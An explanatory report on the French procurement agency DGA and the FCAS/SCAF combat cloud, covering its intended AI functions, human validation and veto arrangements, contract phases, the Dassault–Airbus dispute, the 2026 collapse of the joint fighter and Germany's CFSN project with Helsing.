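# The Direction générale de l'armement and AI in the FCAS/SCAF Combat Cloud

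## The FCAS programme and the role of the French procurement agency

The Future Combat Air System (FCAS; in French Système de combat aérien du futur, SCAF) was a French, German and Spanish programme to build a crewed fighter, drones to fly with it, and a data network, the combat cloud, to link both with other forces. France and Germany launched it in 2017, and Spain joined in 2019. In June 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, gave up the joint fighter after months of deadlock between the companies that were to build it. The combat cloud remained, at least as a stated aim. A German official told AFP, in *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project* (2026), that "the actual core of FCAS", meaning the network, would continue as a European system. If the partners now buy different fighters, those aircraft will still need to exchange data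 when they operate together. *After FCAS* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CSDS, makes this case for a shared digital backbone to connect different aircraft, sensors and weapons.

Some observers doubt the value of this aim. Rinke (2026), in *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*, reported for Reuters that keeping the FCAS name for the cloud was mainly symbolic, since the name is generic and also applies to other systems of this kind. Officials had nonetheless been looking for a way for Macron to give up the fighter without declaring the whole project dead. Archambault (2026), in *The Restructuring of FCAS*, a brief for the German Council on Foreign Relations, called talk of continuing parts of the joint work "illusory", because anything that follows will need new objectives and possibly new teams.

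### The joint core and the national systems

Newspapers use "FCAS" for the whole joint programme, but official usage is more precise. The French Senate's *FCAS*, part of a 2020 report, describes three concentric circles. At the centre is the New Generation Fighter (NGF), the crewed aircraft. The next circle is the Next Generation Weapon System (NGWS), which consists of the fighter, the remote carriers and the combat cloud. Remote carriers are uncrewed aircraft that fly with a crewed fighter to sense, jam, decoy or strike. The combat cloud is the network and software through which aircraft, drones, satellites and command posts share and process data. The outermost circle is FCAS proper, which adds to the NGWS what each country already owns, such as fighters, tankers, reconnaissance aircraft, command systems and satellites.

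Strictly, then, each country was to have its own FCAS, able to work with the others, and only the NGWS was a joint development. France's national part included the Rafale fighter and future cruise missiles developed with the United Kingdom; Germany's and Spain's included the Eurofighter. According to *SCAF/FCAS, NGF, RC, NGWS*, an explainer the French armed forces ministry wrote at the start of the first demonstrator contract, the NGWS would be able to fight alone or in a network with air, naval, land and space systems. The cloud was therefore part of the jointly developed NGWS, but much of its use lay in connecting the NGWS to equipment the partners did not share.

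In practice, joint and national requirements were hard to separate. The senators counted France's wish to land the aircraft on a carrier among the needs that the common system should meet, while French experts whom Archambault consulted placed the carrier and nuclear requirements in the French national part, outside the NGWS. An airframe cannot easily be divided this way, and in 2026 Merz was still objecting that Germany did not need a nuclear-capable jet that could land on a carrier.

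### The DGA's mandate

The Direction générale de l'armement (DGA) is the procurement and technology agency of the French armed forces ministry (Ministère des Armées). Charles de Gaulle created it in 1961 to build the nuclear deterrent. The ministry says the DGA has more than 10,000 staff and is the state's largest investor, with €20 billion of commitments in 2023. The chairman of the National Assembly's defence committee named the agency's five missions at an October 2025 hearing with Emmanuel Chiva, then head of the DGA: equipping and supporting the forces, preparing future systems, steering and supporting the defence industry, promoting cooperation and exports, and maintaining strategic capabilities such as deterrence. The record of that hearing, the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Emmanuel Chiva* (2025), also shows that the head of the DGA runs the equipment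 budget jointly with the chief of the defence staff, which limits the agency's power. The government's 2026 budget bill allocated €47 billion of new commitments and €23 billion of payments to the equipment budget.

Besides buying equipment, the DGA owns test centres and employs engineers who can judge a contractor's design. The Ministère des Armées' *Vision stratégique du délégué général pour l'armement* also calls for the agency to act as the state's own systems architect, fitting together the building blocks of an interconnected defence system itself. Building a combat cloud is that kind of task. However, the strategy states an ambition and does not show how much of the FCAS cloud DGA engineers designed or checked.

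The agency managed the French side of FCAS and was also the contracting authority for all three states, as the French Senate's *The FCAS's Political and Industrial Stages* records. The second role followed from a political bargain in which France took the lead on FCAS and Germany took the lead on a European surveillance drone and a future battle tank. German and Spanish companies therefore worked under contracts signed by the French agency.

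These two jobs could conflict. At the October 2025 hearing, Chiva set out three French red lines: a first operational capability by 2040 at the latest, engines with enough thrust, and freedom to export. He added that his staff were working on these points with their German and Spanish counterparts. He was therefore negotiating for France while heading the agency that had signed for all three countries. This is normal for a lead nation, but it means that the DGA was not a neutral body when it acted "on behalf of the three countries". *A New Head for the French Armaments Directorate* (Tran, 2025) gives Chiva's appointment as 29 July 2022 and the arrival of his successor, the former intelligence officer Patrick Pailloux, as 17 November 2025. Chiva was thus in charge when the DGA signed the largest FCAS contract, but Pailloux had replaced him by the time the joint fighter ended.

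### The air forces, the AI agency and the foreign partners

The air staffs set out the military need. On 26 April 2018 the chief of staff of the French air force and the head of planning at the German defence ministry signed a common requirement, known as the HLCORD, which Spain signed in February 2019. It specified that the system's performance would depend on how well its components worked together. Two industrial teams, one under the French manufacturer Dassault Aviation and one under Airbus, then translated this requirement into aircraft dimensions, numbers of decoy drones and the bandwidth needed for data transfer. The DGA supervised both teams.

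In France, a working group of DGA and air force staff worked on the programme, and the air force also had its own senior officers on it. Defence IQ's *Brigadier General Phillipe Suhr* describes one of them, a fighter pilot, as the project's operational chief. Tran reported that in June 2021 the French, German and Spanish air chiefs visited the main companies for updates on the concept studies and heard a briefing from the combined project team.

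The DGA hosted this combined team of French, German and Spanish officials at Arcueil, just outside Paris, from October 2019. The team had one division for running the programme and another for operational questions. General Jean-Pascal Breton led it in 2020. Emmanuel Thomé, a DGA engineer, became its head in May 2023, according to Defence IQ's *Colonel Emmanuel Thomé*. FlightGlobal reported that Brigadier General Philippe Koffi was the DGA's head of NGWS/FCAS when he spoke at a conference in London on 21 May 2025. Major General Jean-Luc Moritz spoke there as the air force's FCAS director. *Brigadier General Philippe Koffi*, a profile by the conference organiser IQPC, also calls Koffi head of the joint three-nation team, but gives no dates. If the titles describe one post, Koffi took over from Thomé between May 2023 and May 2025.

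Responsibility for AI is more scattered. In 2020 the senators expected the Agence de l'innovation de défense, the ministry's innovation agency, to fund early studies on AI, materials and stealth for FCAS, in cooperation with DGA divisions. Chiva said in 2025 that this agency now had to bring its innovations to full scale through the DGA. The ministry also has a separate AI agency, the Agence ministérielle pour l'intelligence artificielle de défense (AMIAD). La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026) reported in November that the DGA was reviewing its contract clauses to force through open architectures, so that military systems could take in AI from start-ups and AMIAD. On this account, AMIAD supplies AI and the DGA writes the terms that oblige contractors to accommodate it. The review concerns French arms contracts in general and was reported five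 months after the joint fighter project ended, so it suggests what France may demand of a future combat cloud but does not show that AMIAD worked on the FCAS one.

The DGA had to negotiate with its partners. Shephard Media's *FCAS partners move to next phase* reports that talks between the DGA, its Spanish counterpart DGAM and the German defence ministry produced an agreement on the terms of the second demonstrator contract on 17 May 2021. The DGA's authority to sign contracts did not give it control of German money. The budget committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, can approve or reject any defence project of €25 million or more, and FCAS contracts far exceeded that threshold.

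### The contract stages

The FCAS programme began at a Franco-German defence council on 13 July 2017, where the two governments agreed to develop a replacement for their current fighters together. The first contract followed on 6 February 2019, for a two-year, €65 million joint concept study to compare about ten possible architectures and refine the most promising. Eight days later Spain signed a letter of intent to join, and on 17 June 2019, at the Paris Air Show, the three countries' defence ministers signed the framework agreement for the joint studies.

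A series of contracts for demonstrators followed. A demonstrator is built early in a weapons programme to expose problems while they are still cheap to fix, and it may differ from the final aircraft in scale and materials, unlike a prototype, which comes late and is nearly the finished product. None of the FCAS contracts paid for aircraft that would enter service.

Phase 1A began in February 2020 and was to last 18 months. Its purpose was to mature the technologies and specify the demonstrations that would follow. The French ministry put its value at €150 million and the Senate at €155 million, with France and Germany splitting the cost equally. According to the Senate's approximate breakdown, €90 million went to the fighter, €20 million to the remote carriers, €18 million to the engine and €15 million, about a tenth of the total, to the combat cloud. Sources differ on Spain's involvement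 at this stage. Shephard Media's *FCAS Phase 1A framework contract awarded* reported that Spain would join from Phase 1B, while the French ministry already listed Indra and the Spanish branch of Airbus among the companies involved, and the senators expected the Spanish contracts in July 2020.

The DGA awarded the Phase 1B contract on 15 December 2022, nearly nineteen months after the governments' agreement of May 2021, because the companies did not settle their own terms until 1 December. The Ministère des Armées' *Notification du contrat pour la prochaine phase du projet SCAF* (2022) put the first tranche at more than €3 billion over about 36 months, and the total at nearly €8 billion if the states took up the optional Phase 2. Tran reported that the companies' own figure for Phase 1B was €3.2 billion. Phase 1B was to define the architecture of the fighter demonstrator, and Phase 2 was to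 work out the details, then build, test and fly the hardware. The expected first flight slipped from 2026 in the Phase 1A announcement to 2027 in the French defence minister's remarks of May 2021, and to the end of the decade by May 2025.

At that point Koffi still sounded confident. He counted over 800 deliverables and more than 3,000 engineers at around 144 companies, and he expected Phase 2 to start in mid-2026. These figures come from the official in charge of the work, and they measure activity rather than how well any component worked. In October 2025 Chiva was still describing efforts to get into Phase 2, which the programme never reached.

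The contract structure explains why trouble with the fighter also stopped work on the cloud. The NGWS consisted of seven work packages, or pillars (fighter, engine, remote carriers, cloud, simulation, sensors and stealth), and Archambault describes a rule that all of them should change phases together so that the parts would fit. Early cloud work needed only general information about the fighter, but building a demonstrator required much more. With the aircraft's design in dispute, the partners could not issue the next contracts. Phase 1B's original term implied an end in late 2025, but some work evidently continued, since Sprenger (2026), in *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech*, reported in June 2026 that existing contracts would end that year.

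These sums are far smaller than the €100 billion often cited in the press. Rinke, for example, gives that figure for the whole project without a breakdown. The concept study, Phase 1A and the first tranche of Phase 1B come to roughly €3.4 billion, excluding smaller additions to Phase 1A, and Phase 2 would have brought the total to a little over €8 billion. The €100 billion is what the partners might eventually have spent, so it is not the cost of the failure, let alone the budget of the combat cloud.

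Much of the technical and contractual detail is not public, and Rinke describes the cloud itself as classified. Published designs and flight trials can show what engineers intended and what worked under test conditions. Contracts and parliamentary testimony are better evidence of who had which obligations, though witnesses often had a stake in the dispute. The main public source on responsible AI is the deliberation of a German expert commission that Airbus and the research institute Fraunhofer FKIE started in 2019. It can show what the commission's members thought the system ought to do, but not what anyone built.

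## Designs and flight trials: how the combat cloud and its AI were meant to work

Public descriptions of the cloud come mainly from the company that led the work and from the air forces that hoped to use it. In an article, Airbus compares the cloud with Android, which combines a communications layer such as 5G or Wi-Fi, an operating system, and applications that many companies write. In the military version, Ignacio Rosell of Airbus explains, fighters, drones, warships, satellites and soldiers on the ground take the place of phones. Data links connect them, a common operating system lets them work together, and applications add abilities such as directing drones from a cockpit.

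Airbus wanted this operating system to accept applications from any company and to connect existing aircraft, such as the A400M transport and the A330 MRTT tanker. Today's aircraft make that difficult. General Jérôme Bellanger, head of the French Air and Space Force, told deputies in October 2025 that the A400M and the current Rafale rely on proprietary systems that are much too closed, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 10* (2025). He wanted free access to his aircraft's data and the ability to change their software quickly, without which a combat cloud would receive only what each manufacturer chose to release.

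### From sensor to decision

Link 16, the data link NATO air forces use, already lets aircraft from different manufacturers, including Rafales, Eurofighters, Gripens and F-35s, share tactical information in real time (thewaldbrief, *Sorry Maverick, It's Combat Cloud Time!*). The combat cloud was meant to go further by combining this information automatically and using AI to suggest how to respond.

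Sensors on aircraft, drones, ships, satellites and the ground send their readings over data links, and software fuses them into one picture that every participant can use. AI then analyses the situation and recommends actions in order of priority. A person decides what to do, and the network passes the resulting tasks to the aircraft or drones best placed to carry them out. Their sensors send back data on what happened, and the cycle repeats.

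Fusion means working out which reports concern the same object and then combining them. Suppose two aircraft measure the position of a radar along the same line, one with a standard error of 300 metres and the other with 400 metres. If the errors are independent, the best method weights each measurement by the inverse of its squared error. The more accurate aircraft then gets 64% of the weight, and the standard error of the combined estimate falls to 240 metres. (These numbers are illustrative and do not come from FCAS.)

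The calculation goes wrong if the reports are not independent. The first aircraft's measurement might reach a fighter twice, once directly and once relayed by a drone. Software that mistakes the two copies for separate measurements will calculate an error of about 212 metres, when the true figure is still 300. A network with many relays therefore has to record where each report came from to avoid overstating the certainty of its picture.

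### Jamming and national secrets

An enemy will try to cut the combat cloud's links. In June 2023 the French, German and Spanish air chiefs signed, but did not publish, a common concept for collaborative air combat. General Jean-Luc Moritz, the French air force's FCAS director, described its main points to Machi for *FCAS air chiefs rally around ‘collaborative’ air combat concept* (2023). He called the cloud the project's main challenge. It needed a mesh of different kinds of link with no single point of failure, and it had to withstand jamming and cyberattack without giving away the aircraft's positions.

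In a mesh, each aircraft can pass on messages for the others. If jamming blocks the link between a drone and a fighter, the message can travel through another drone. But relays do not help an aircraft that has lost every link, or a formation that has lost contact with the ground. If a central server did all the fusion, aircraft cut off from it would have only their own raw sensor data. The fusion software therefore has to run on the aircraft too, so that each can keep its own copy of the picture and update it with whatever reports still arrive. Two groups that lose contact with each other will develop different pictures over time, which the software must reconcile once the link returns.

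The French senators Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc (2026), in *Les drones, la lutte anti-drones et l’usage de l’intelligence artificielle*, list limited computing capacity, power supply and heat removal among the constraints on onboard AI. They were writing about military AI in general, but a small drone in a combat cloud would face the same problems. Designers would have to decide which calculations each aircraft needs to do without a connection and which can wait for one.

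Satellites would carry traffic over longer distances. Bellanger told deputies in April 2026 that the OneWeb constellation was indispensable for future collaborative combat because of its data rates, short delays and worldwide coverage (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 55*, 2026). He added that OneWeb would not be enough by itself and that France would need backup constellations.

The partners also needed to share a network while withholding some of their data from one another. One method attaches an owner and access rights to each stream of data, so that the software can check who may see it. A French aircraft could then send a German one a radar's location without revealing which sensor found it. According to thewaldbrief, only the American company Palantir offers software of this kind that armed forces have proved in operations. The newsletter also finds it hard to imagine France putting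 information about its nuclear deterrent on a multinational cloud. Bellanger made a similar point more cautiously in April, saying that connectivity should be shared but that France, as a nuclear power, would have its own requirements.

Fusion makes access rules harder to apply. If a secret French sensor contributes to a position estimate, the system needs a rule for whether the estimate is secret too. A strict rule would leave partners with a poorer picture, while a loose one could let them infer what the sensor can do.

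### What the AI would decide

Airbus describes two ways of dividing the work between AI and people. Normally the AI would recommend actions and a person would validate them. When events moved quickly, the person would only decide whether to veto the recommendations, and the AI would automate the steps that followed. The difference matters most when the person does nothing, because the action would then go ahead under the veto arrangement but not under validation.

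The main functions fall on different sides of this line. Neither Airbus nor Moritz sorted them this way, so the right-hand column is inferred from the public descriptions.

| Function | What the software would do | Advises or acts? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor fusion | Combine reports from many sources into one picture | Acts on the data; nobody approves each combination |
| Target recognition | Identify what the sensors have found | Advises, but an error affects every later step |
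| Mission planning | Recommend actions and their order | Advises under validation; acts if nobody vetoes |
| Drone coordination | Fly the drones and divide up a task among them | Acts within the task that the crew has set |
| Pilot workload | Select information and help the pilot manage the battle | Mostly advises, but decides what the pilot sees first |

In the French plans that followed FCAS, AI had an advisory role in mission planning. *French Air Force plans loyal wingman flight in 2028* (Ruitenberg, 2026) reports that an official of AMIAD, the ministry's AI agency, described "mission autonomy" as AI that helps pilots with planning, decisions in flight and analysis afterwards.

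Marc Paskowski, who headed the cloud work at Airbus, said the system would remain under the full control of a responsible human operator in all circumstances. A veto gives the operator that control only if there is time to understand the recommendation and a working link to block it. Airbus's article does not specify how long the operator would have, or whether the veto would cover the use of weapons.

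### Directing drones from a cockpit

In crewed-uncrewed teaming, the crew gives a drone a task, such as searching an area, and software flies it. The software is needed because a pilot in combat cannot steer several other aircraft by hand. Moritz said that the joint fighter would be a "command fighter" that could fight alone but also control drones and command other combat aircraft. AI and data links would help its pilot with this extra work. The drones would use teaming and swarming tactics to make the formation less predictable to an enemy.

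Remote carriers were to range from light ones, cheap enough to lose in large numbers, to heavy ones closer to small combat aircraft. Bellanger's account of French needs in April 2026 shows why an air force would want both. He described larger drones that would be armed, reusable, somewhat stealthy and cheaper than a fighter. They would open a gap in enemy air defences and take risks that a crewed aircraft should not. The crew of an accompanying aircraft or a distant command post could direct them. Cheaper drones would help by jamming, deceiving or overwhelming the defences.

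A drone that loses contact can continue its task, circle until the link returns or fly home. Its designers or operators have to choose before the mission, and neither Airbus nor Moritz specified which option FCAS drones would follow. The question is becoming more pressing because, according to Le Gleut and colleagues, near-total jamming on parts of the front in Ukraine requires drones to act with increasing autonomy.

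Lost contact is a particular problem under the veto arrangement, because the operator's silence could mean either agreement or an objection blocked by jamming. Treating lost contact as a veto would be the cautious solution, but it would also let an enemy stop the drone by jamming it.

An invented reconnaissance mission shows how these functions fit together. A fighter crew wants to know whether an enemy has moved an air-defence radar into a valley. The crew assigns two drones to search the valley, which is the first human decision. Software plans their routes and flies the drones there. One drone detects a radar signal, but jamming blocks its link to the fighter, so the other drone relays its report. The fighter's computer combines the report with an earlier satellite observation and displays the radar's probable position.

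The AI then recommends sending the second drone closer to take a picture. This drone is also the relay, so moving it could cut off the first one. The crew again decides, either accepting that risk or waiting. In Airbus's high-tempo arrangement, however, the drone would leave unless the crew objected. If the picture confirms the radar's position, the network sends partner aircraft an update that omits any details the access rules protect. Attacking the radar would be a different task and require a new decision.

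### What has flown

The complete system never flew. Airbus expected demonstrators of the fighter and the remote carriers to make their first flights, connected to the cloud, in 2028 or 2029. The partners abandoned the joint fighter before reaching the contract stage that would have funded building the demonstrators.

Work on some of the parts began much earlier, in 2018, when the DGA commissioned Dassault and the electronics company Thales to study how AI could share work with the crew of a combat aircraft. Such a study, in this case called Man-Machine Teaming, can identify useful functions and compare designs, but it cannot show how they would perform in a jammed network.

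Airbus has released a remote carrier demonstrator, a test vehicle rather than a finished drone, from an A400M transport aircraft in flight. The company calls this the world's first successful launch and operation of a remote carrier demonstrator from an A400M. Its article gives no date, number of flights or performance figures, and does not claim that AI fused data or assigned tasks during the flight. The trial therefore supports the idea that large transports could bring small drones close to a battle, but it provides little evidence about the combat cloud.

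The next French trials are part of HypAIRion, a national project involving the air force, the DGA and AMIAD. In October 2025, Bellanger told deputies that the Mirage 2000, a 1980s fighter, was becoming a test bed for on-board AI at the Mont-de-Marsan air base. A year later, Ruitenberg reported that the air force was adding a new computer to two Mirage 2000s and planned to start testing by the end of 2026. The extra computer lets engineers try new software without rebuilding the aircraft's existing system, which avoids part of the problem of closed architectures.

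HypAIRion is also due to fly crewed fighters with combat drones in 2028. AMIAD is to supply AI for command and control and for mission autonomy. The state intends to own the overall architecture while companies join or leave. According to Le Gleut and colleagues, AMIAD already uses AI to coordinate different machines in Pendragon, a French army robotics project that combines aerial drones with ground robots. That experience may help, but keeping formation with a fast jet and sharing data with another country's air force are different problems.

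France has not settled which drones to use. On 3 December 2026, La Lettre's *La tentation américaine du général Bellanger met Dassault sur la défensive* reported that Bellanger was considering three large American drone makers for a series of collaborative combat tests. Dassault, which has no suitable drone for 2028, was leading the opposition on grounds of sovereignty. French crews could still learn to direct uncrewed aircraft with American drones, but the tests would be less useful for showing whether France can control all the software and data involved.

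Airbus's A400M launch and the Mirage work each deal with one part of the design. By their organisers' accounts, neither combines aircraft from several countries, a shared picture, AI recommendations and national access rules. These parts depend on one another, so success with each alone would not show that the cloud works. For example, the relay problem in fusion appears only when several aircraft exchange reports, and conflicts over secrecy arise only if those aircraft belong to different states.

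### The dispute over the concept

Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, is sceptical of the combat cloud. "A cloud is a cloud, and a cloud is water vapour," he told the French Senate's defence committee on 1 July 2026, as quoted in Großwald's *Dassault's Trappier Floats a Super-Rafale Fallback and Confirms an Airbus Eurodrone Rupture* (2026). He also said he could not see how a joint cloud would survive Germany's wish for its own satellite constellation.

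That objection has some merit, because the aircraft may end up on separate networks if each country buys its own satellites and terminals. But separate constellations could also provide the backup wanted by Bellanger, who had said in April that France should look at what the Germans were developing. The aircraft would have to be able to use both constellations, which depends largely on whether the two countries agree on common technical standards, an issue Trappier did not address in his remark.

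Trappier also had a commercial interest in the answer. According to thewaldbrief, Dassault wanted its aircraft to host the network, while Airbus wanted a network that any aircraft could join. Airbus's design would make the fighter less central and give Airbus more influence. Yet Trappier's fallback, an improved Rafale he called a "Super-Rafale", would need much of the same technology. This is the planned F5 version, which Bellanger had described in October 2025 as able to work in a cloud and send orders to other aircraft. Trappier's complaint is therefore more convincing as an attack on the joint Franco-German project than as a case against connected aircraft.

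Bellanger has consistently defended the joint project. At the October 2025 hearing he said that the partners absolutely had to stay united on the cloud, even while the companies were fighting over the aircraft. In April 2026 he warned that failure would leave Europe with the problem it already had with the F-35, which he said "communicates with nobody". That was an exaggeration, since the F-35 can exchange standard messages over Link 16, but those messages convey far less than a full sensor picture.

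He returned to the subject on 14 October 2026, after the joint fighter project had ended. *France to go it alone on next-gen combat aircraft after FCAS collapse* (Ruitenberg, 2026) reports that he told deputies the years of work had not been wasted. He named the cloud as one of several areas of progress, along with the aircraft, drones, stealth and connectivity, and did not rank it above the others. But he singled it out as work that France must "absolutely continue" with Germany, even though the next fighter would be a national project.

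Bellanger spoke for the force that would have to fight beside its neighbours, and he gave no test results showing how far the cloud had advanced. He and his German counterpart want common operational requirements for it. The air chiefs had already signed a common concept in 2023, but it did not decide which companies would control the connections between their aircraft. To address this, Bellanger had proposed in April that governments set a European reference architecture that manufacturers would have to follow, as American arms companies must follow one set by Washington.

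## Contracts and hearings: who got which work and what became of it

In FCAS, the governments left much of the common architecture to the companies. The three national lead companies, Dassault, Airbus Germany and Spain's Indra, were to work out a plan known as Item Zero, which would set the specifications of the NGWS and define how its parts connected. The seven pillars came under this plan. Archambault, who interviewed people in government, the armed forces, research and industry, divides the work as follows.

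| Pillar | Lead | Partners |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter (NGF) | Dassault | Airbus Germany, Airbus Spain |
| Engine | Safran (design and integration), MTU Aero (services) | ITP Aero |
| Remote carriers | Airbus Germany, which also had the heavy carriers | MBDA (light carriers), Satnus |
| Combat cloud | Airbus Germany | Thales, Indra |
| Sensors | Indra | Thales, the German consortium FCMS |
| Simulation | No overall lead named | Dassault, Airbus Germany, Indra |
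| Stealth | No overall lead named | Dassault, Airbus Germany, Airbus Spain |

Some accounts list eight pillars, probably because they include Item Zero. Articles also differ on who led the cloud. Dumont (2026), in *Combat Cloud*, calls Thales the lead partner and says it won a hard-fought contest in 2019. Archambault's more detailed breakdown lists Airbus Germany as the lead and Thales as the French partner. Dumont most likely means that Thales led the French share.

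### Why the cloud work went well and then stopped

Airbus, Thales and Indra each controlled their own package within the cloud pillar. The engine work was divided similarly, with Germany's MTU taking the front of the engine and France's Safran the rear. This left fewer joint decisions to argue about, and Archambault credits it with reducing conflict, but several interviewees thought it could also limit technological development. That concern is plausible for a cloud because its value lies in the connections between components, which may not improve even if each company builds its own component well.

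This independence lasted only while the cloud could be developed separately from the aircraft. A demonstrator depended on answers from the fighter pillar and Item Zero, and Dassault and Airbus had leading roles in both. Their dispute therefore kept the cloud from reaching Phase 2, although they were not arguing about the cloud. According to Archambault, work on the NGWS had largely stopped by June 2026.

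The contracts and pillar lists do not reveal how well the cloud software worked, and Archambault's praise concerns cooperation between the companies.

### The dispute over the fighter

Dassault nominally led the fighter pillar, but decisions required the agreement of Airbus Germany and Airbus Spain. Trappier wanted what he called a "best athlete" model, in which Dassault would choose the subcontractors, divide the work according to need and lead the whole pillar. He argued that clear leadership would produce a better and cheaper aircraft on schedule, and he denied wanting to use German money to strengthen French industry.

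Airbus said it accepted Dassault as prime contractor but wanted "interdependency". *From Fighter to Cloud* (Tran, 2026) describes this as a sharing of technology, management and work that reflected the Airbus units in Germany and Spain. Dassault wanted Airbus to be a subcontractor. The distinction matters because a subcontractor can build parts to another company's design without learning to design the whole aircraft. Germany and Spain were paying for a fighter they would have to maintain and upgrade for decades.

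The division of work made the argument worse. France and Germany had begun with equal halves, but when Spain joined in 2019, each country was to get a third. Since Airbus represented both Germany and Spain on the fighter, it held two thirds and Dassault one third. Tran reports that Dassault responded by asking for 51% of Phase 2. Archambault mentions reports from spring 2025 that Dassault had demanded 80%, which the company denies.

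A bigger share alone would not have given Dassault control. If every partner must agree, a company with a third of the work can block a decision as easily as one with 51%. Archambault therefore dismisses Trappier's complaint about being outnumbered and blames the paralysis on the lack of unanimity. A compromise on percentages was also unlikely to settle the matter because Dassault was asking for the right to decide.

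The air forces also wanted different aircraft. France needed to replace the Rafale and its remaining Mirage 2000 ground-attack aircraft, and did not necessarily put stealth first. Germany and Spain wanted a successor to the Eurofighter that was better at stealth, electronic warfare and air-to-air combat. Germany had also ordered American F-35s, which changed what it needed from a second fighter. As late as September 2025, Trappier told a parliamentary commission that the partners had not agreed on the aircraft's size.

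Company heads have their own interests at stake in such hearings, so Trappier's testimony is strong evidence of what Dassault wanted but weaker evidence of who caused the deadlock. The opposite account, that Dassault was the specific obstacle, needs similar caution because Archambault attributes it to German political and industry experts.

Archambault concludes that industry failed largely because governments had failed to decide. *FCAS: Breaking the deadlock* (2026), from the Paris research institute IRIS, is harsher. It accuses German leaders of accepting France's nuclear and carrier requirements at the start and then pretending to discover them ten years later, and it criticises both countries for putting their companies' interests ahead of their armed forces' needs. According to Tran, IRIS's deputy director, Jean-Pierre Maulny, faults the original 2017 bargain. Maulny thinks the governments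 chose equal shares under French leadership without asking whether that combination could work, and that Dassault should have had more of the fighter because it had more expertise.

The case for blaming the governments is persuasive on requirements, since no company could decide whether Germany needed an aircraft that lands on a carrier, but it is less complete on leadership. One French analyst told Tran that Dassault, a family-controlled company, might have refused an equal partnership even if Macron's office had asked for one. Governments could have stopped funding the project earlier, but they could not easily have made two competitors trust each other with their designs.

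### June 2026 and after

On 8 June 2026 the German chancellery told news agencies that Germany was withdrawing its support for the joint fighter. Macron's office confirmed the collapse and attributed the decision to Berlin, saying the German authorities had considered it impossible to put further pressure on the companies.

Merz proposed a replacement two days later, at the opening of the ILA Berlin air show. He wanted France and Germany to make a combat cloud their central joint defence project, with command and control across air, land, sea and space. This was broader than a network designed around one new fighter. The defence ministers were to work out the details before the two governments met in July. Aviation Week's *German Chancellor Teases Defense Work With France After FCAS Split* reports that Merz expected agreement on new defence cooperation that month.

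Boursorama's *Quel successeur au Rafale sans le Scaf?* (2026) reports that the French armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, told the Senate on 10 June that France could build its next fighter itself by 2040, and that the money already invested in FCAS would help it continue the work.

Her junior minister, Alice Rufo, addressed the rest of the programme in an answer, published on 18 June, to the deputy Sabine Thillaye, who had asked whether the cloud, AI and electronic warfare were also under threat. The Assemblée nationale's *Europe de la défense* records Rufo's reply that companies had worked together successfully on the cloud, connectivity, combat drones, AI and collaborative combat, and that France should build on this. She judged success by agreement between companies, cited no technical results and promised no new cloud contract. For joint work with Germany, she singled out long-range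 strike weapons.

Fourteen French and German researchers made a more specific proposal in the magazine *Challenges* on 16 July. According to Dumont, they wanted the two countries to save the shared architecture and give up on reviving the joint aircraft. Any fighter, drone or munition could then be certified to connect to the architecture, though someone would still have to write the standards and pay for the tests.

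The day before Macron and Merz were due to meet at the Franco-German council in Brühl and Nörvenich, Dumont cited a report in *La Libre* in which a source at the French presidency did not expect the cloud to come up. The expected subjects included missile detection and space cooperation. The report predates the meeting, so it cannot show what the leaders discussed. But Bellanger was still urging deputies in October to continue the cloud work with Germany, which suggests that Merz's proposal had not yet become a firm joint programme.

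By then the wider political bargain, which had given Germany the lead on a future tank (the MGCS), was also in trouble. On 8 October the French chief of the defence staff told parliamentarians that Germany had pulled out of that project as well, according to *After the Fighter, the Tank* (Tran, 2026). The French government then tried to limit the damage.

The existing FCAS contracts were due to end during 2026, and because the programme did not reach Phase 2, the DGA had no next joint contract to award. The DGA could sign for Germany and Spain only under the joint programme, so France and Germany would have to decide again who signs for a new shared cloud. Germany has less reason to give the DGA that role now that the deal trading leadership of FCAS for leadership of the tank has broken down. The DGA's later awards, for the Rafale, are French national contracts.

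### Germany's CFSN

Germany had begun preparing a national alternative before the fighter project collapsed. In November 2025 its military procurement office, the BAAINBw, presented plans for the Combat Fighter System Nucleus (CFSN), a project for a combat cloud and combat drones. Dumont reports that a German official later described CFSN as the structural successor to FCAS. The stated requirement was about 400 heavy combat drones, with deliveries from 2029.

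The most detailed account of the first contract comes from defence ministry documents seen by Politico. The Next Web's *Germany wants Helsing to build the brain of its next air war* (2026) summarises them. The ministry planned to pay €580 million to Helsing, a Munich defence AI company founded in 2021. Helsing would supply:

- two experimental uncrewed combat aircraft
- two ground control stations and the associated ground equipment
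- the operating system and the software that lets the drones act autonomously
- a reference architecture, owned by the government, to which other companies could connect their products

Reports differ on the price and on whether there was a tender. IRIS gives a price of €500 million and reports no tender, while Dumont describes a €580 million tender restricted to German companies. The ministry documents explain most of the difference. Officials compared four possible main contractors (Helsing, Airbus Defence and Space, MBDA Germany and Diehl Defence) and concluded that only Helsing had supplied all the required evidence. But they planned to use a national-security exemption to avoid a normal EU tender, so they compared candidates without an open competition. The €500 million looks like a rounded figure. Dumont's list of eligible companies seems to mix Helsing's competitors with its partners,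 since the documents name Hensoldt and Rohde & Schwarz as subcontractors. They also name MBDA Germany as a subcontractor, although it was one of the four candidates.

Officials saw a contradiction in having one company design an architecture that was supposed to prevent dependence on a single supplier. Government ownership could help, provided the state receives enough documentation and has enough engineers for another company to take over. The state would also bear some of the risk, because it would reimburse Helsing for experimental work up to a price ceiling instead of buying a finished product. A second stage in 2027 might go ahead without another vote in the Bundestag's budget committee.

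The project has since produced at least one delivery. Helsing announced on 4 November 2026 that it had given the BAAINBw the source code for the first version of the mission software, MissionOSBw, according to Großwald's *Helsing Hands BAAINBw the MissionOSBw Source Code* (2026). The state can now inspect the program and potentially have others change it, which would be difficult with only the compiled software. The handover does not show that the software can control drones in combat or exchange data with a French aircraft.

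Helsing had already worked on AI for the German side of FCAS. In August 2023 the BAAINBw hired a consortium of Helsing, a Rohde & Schwarz subsidiary and IBM's German company to provide an "AI backbone" (Helsing, 2023). This was a platform for developing FCAS AI, separate from the combat cloud itself. Helsing's *AI backbone for FCAS operational* (2024) reports a first release nine months after the contract began. "Operational" here means that developers could use the platform, and the claim comes from its supplier.

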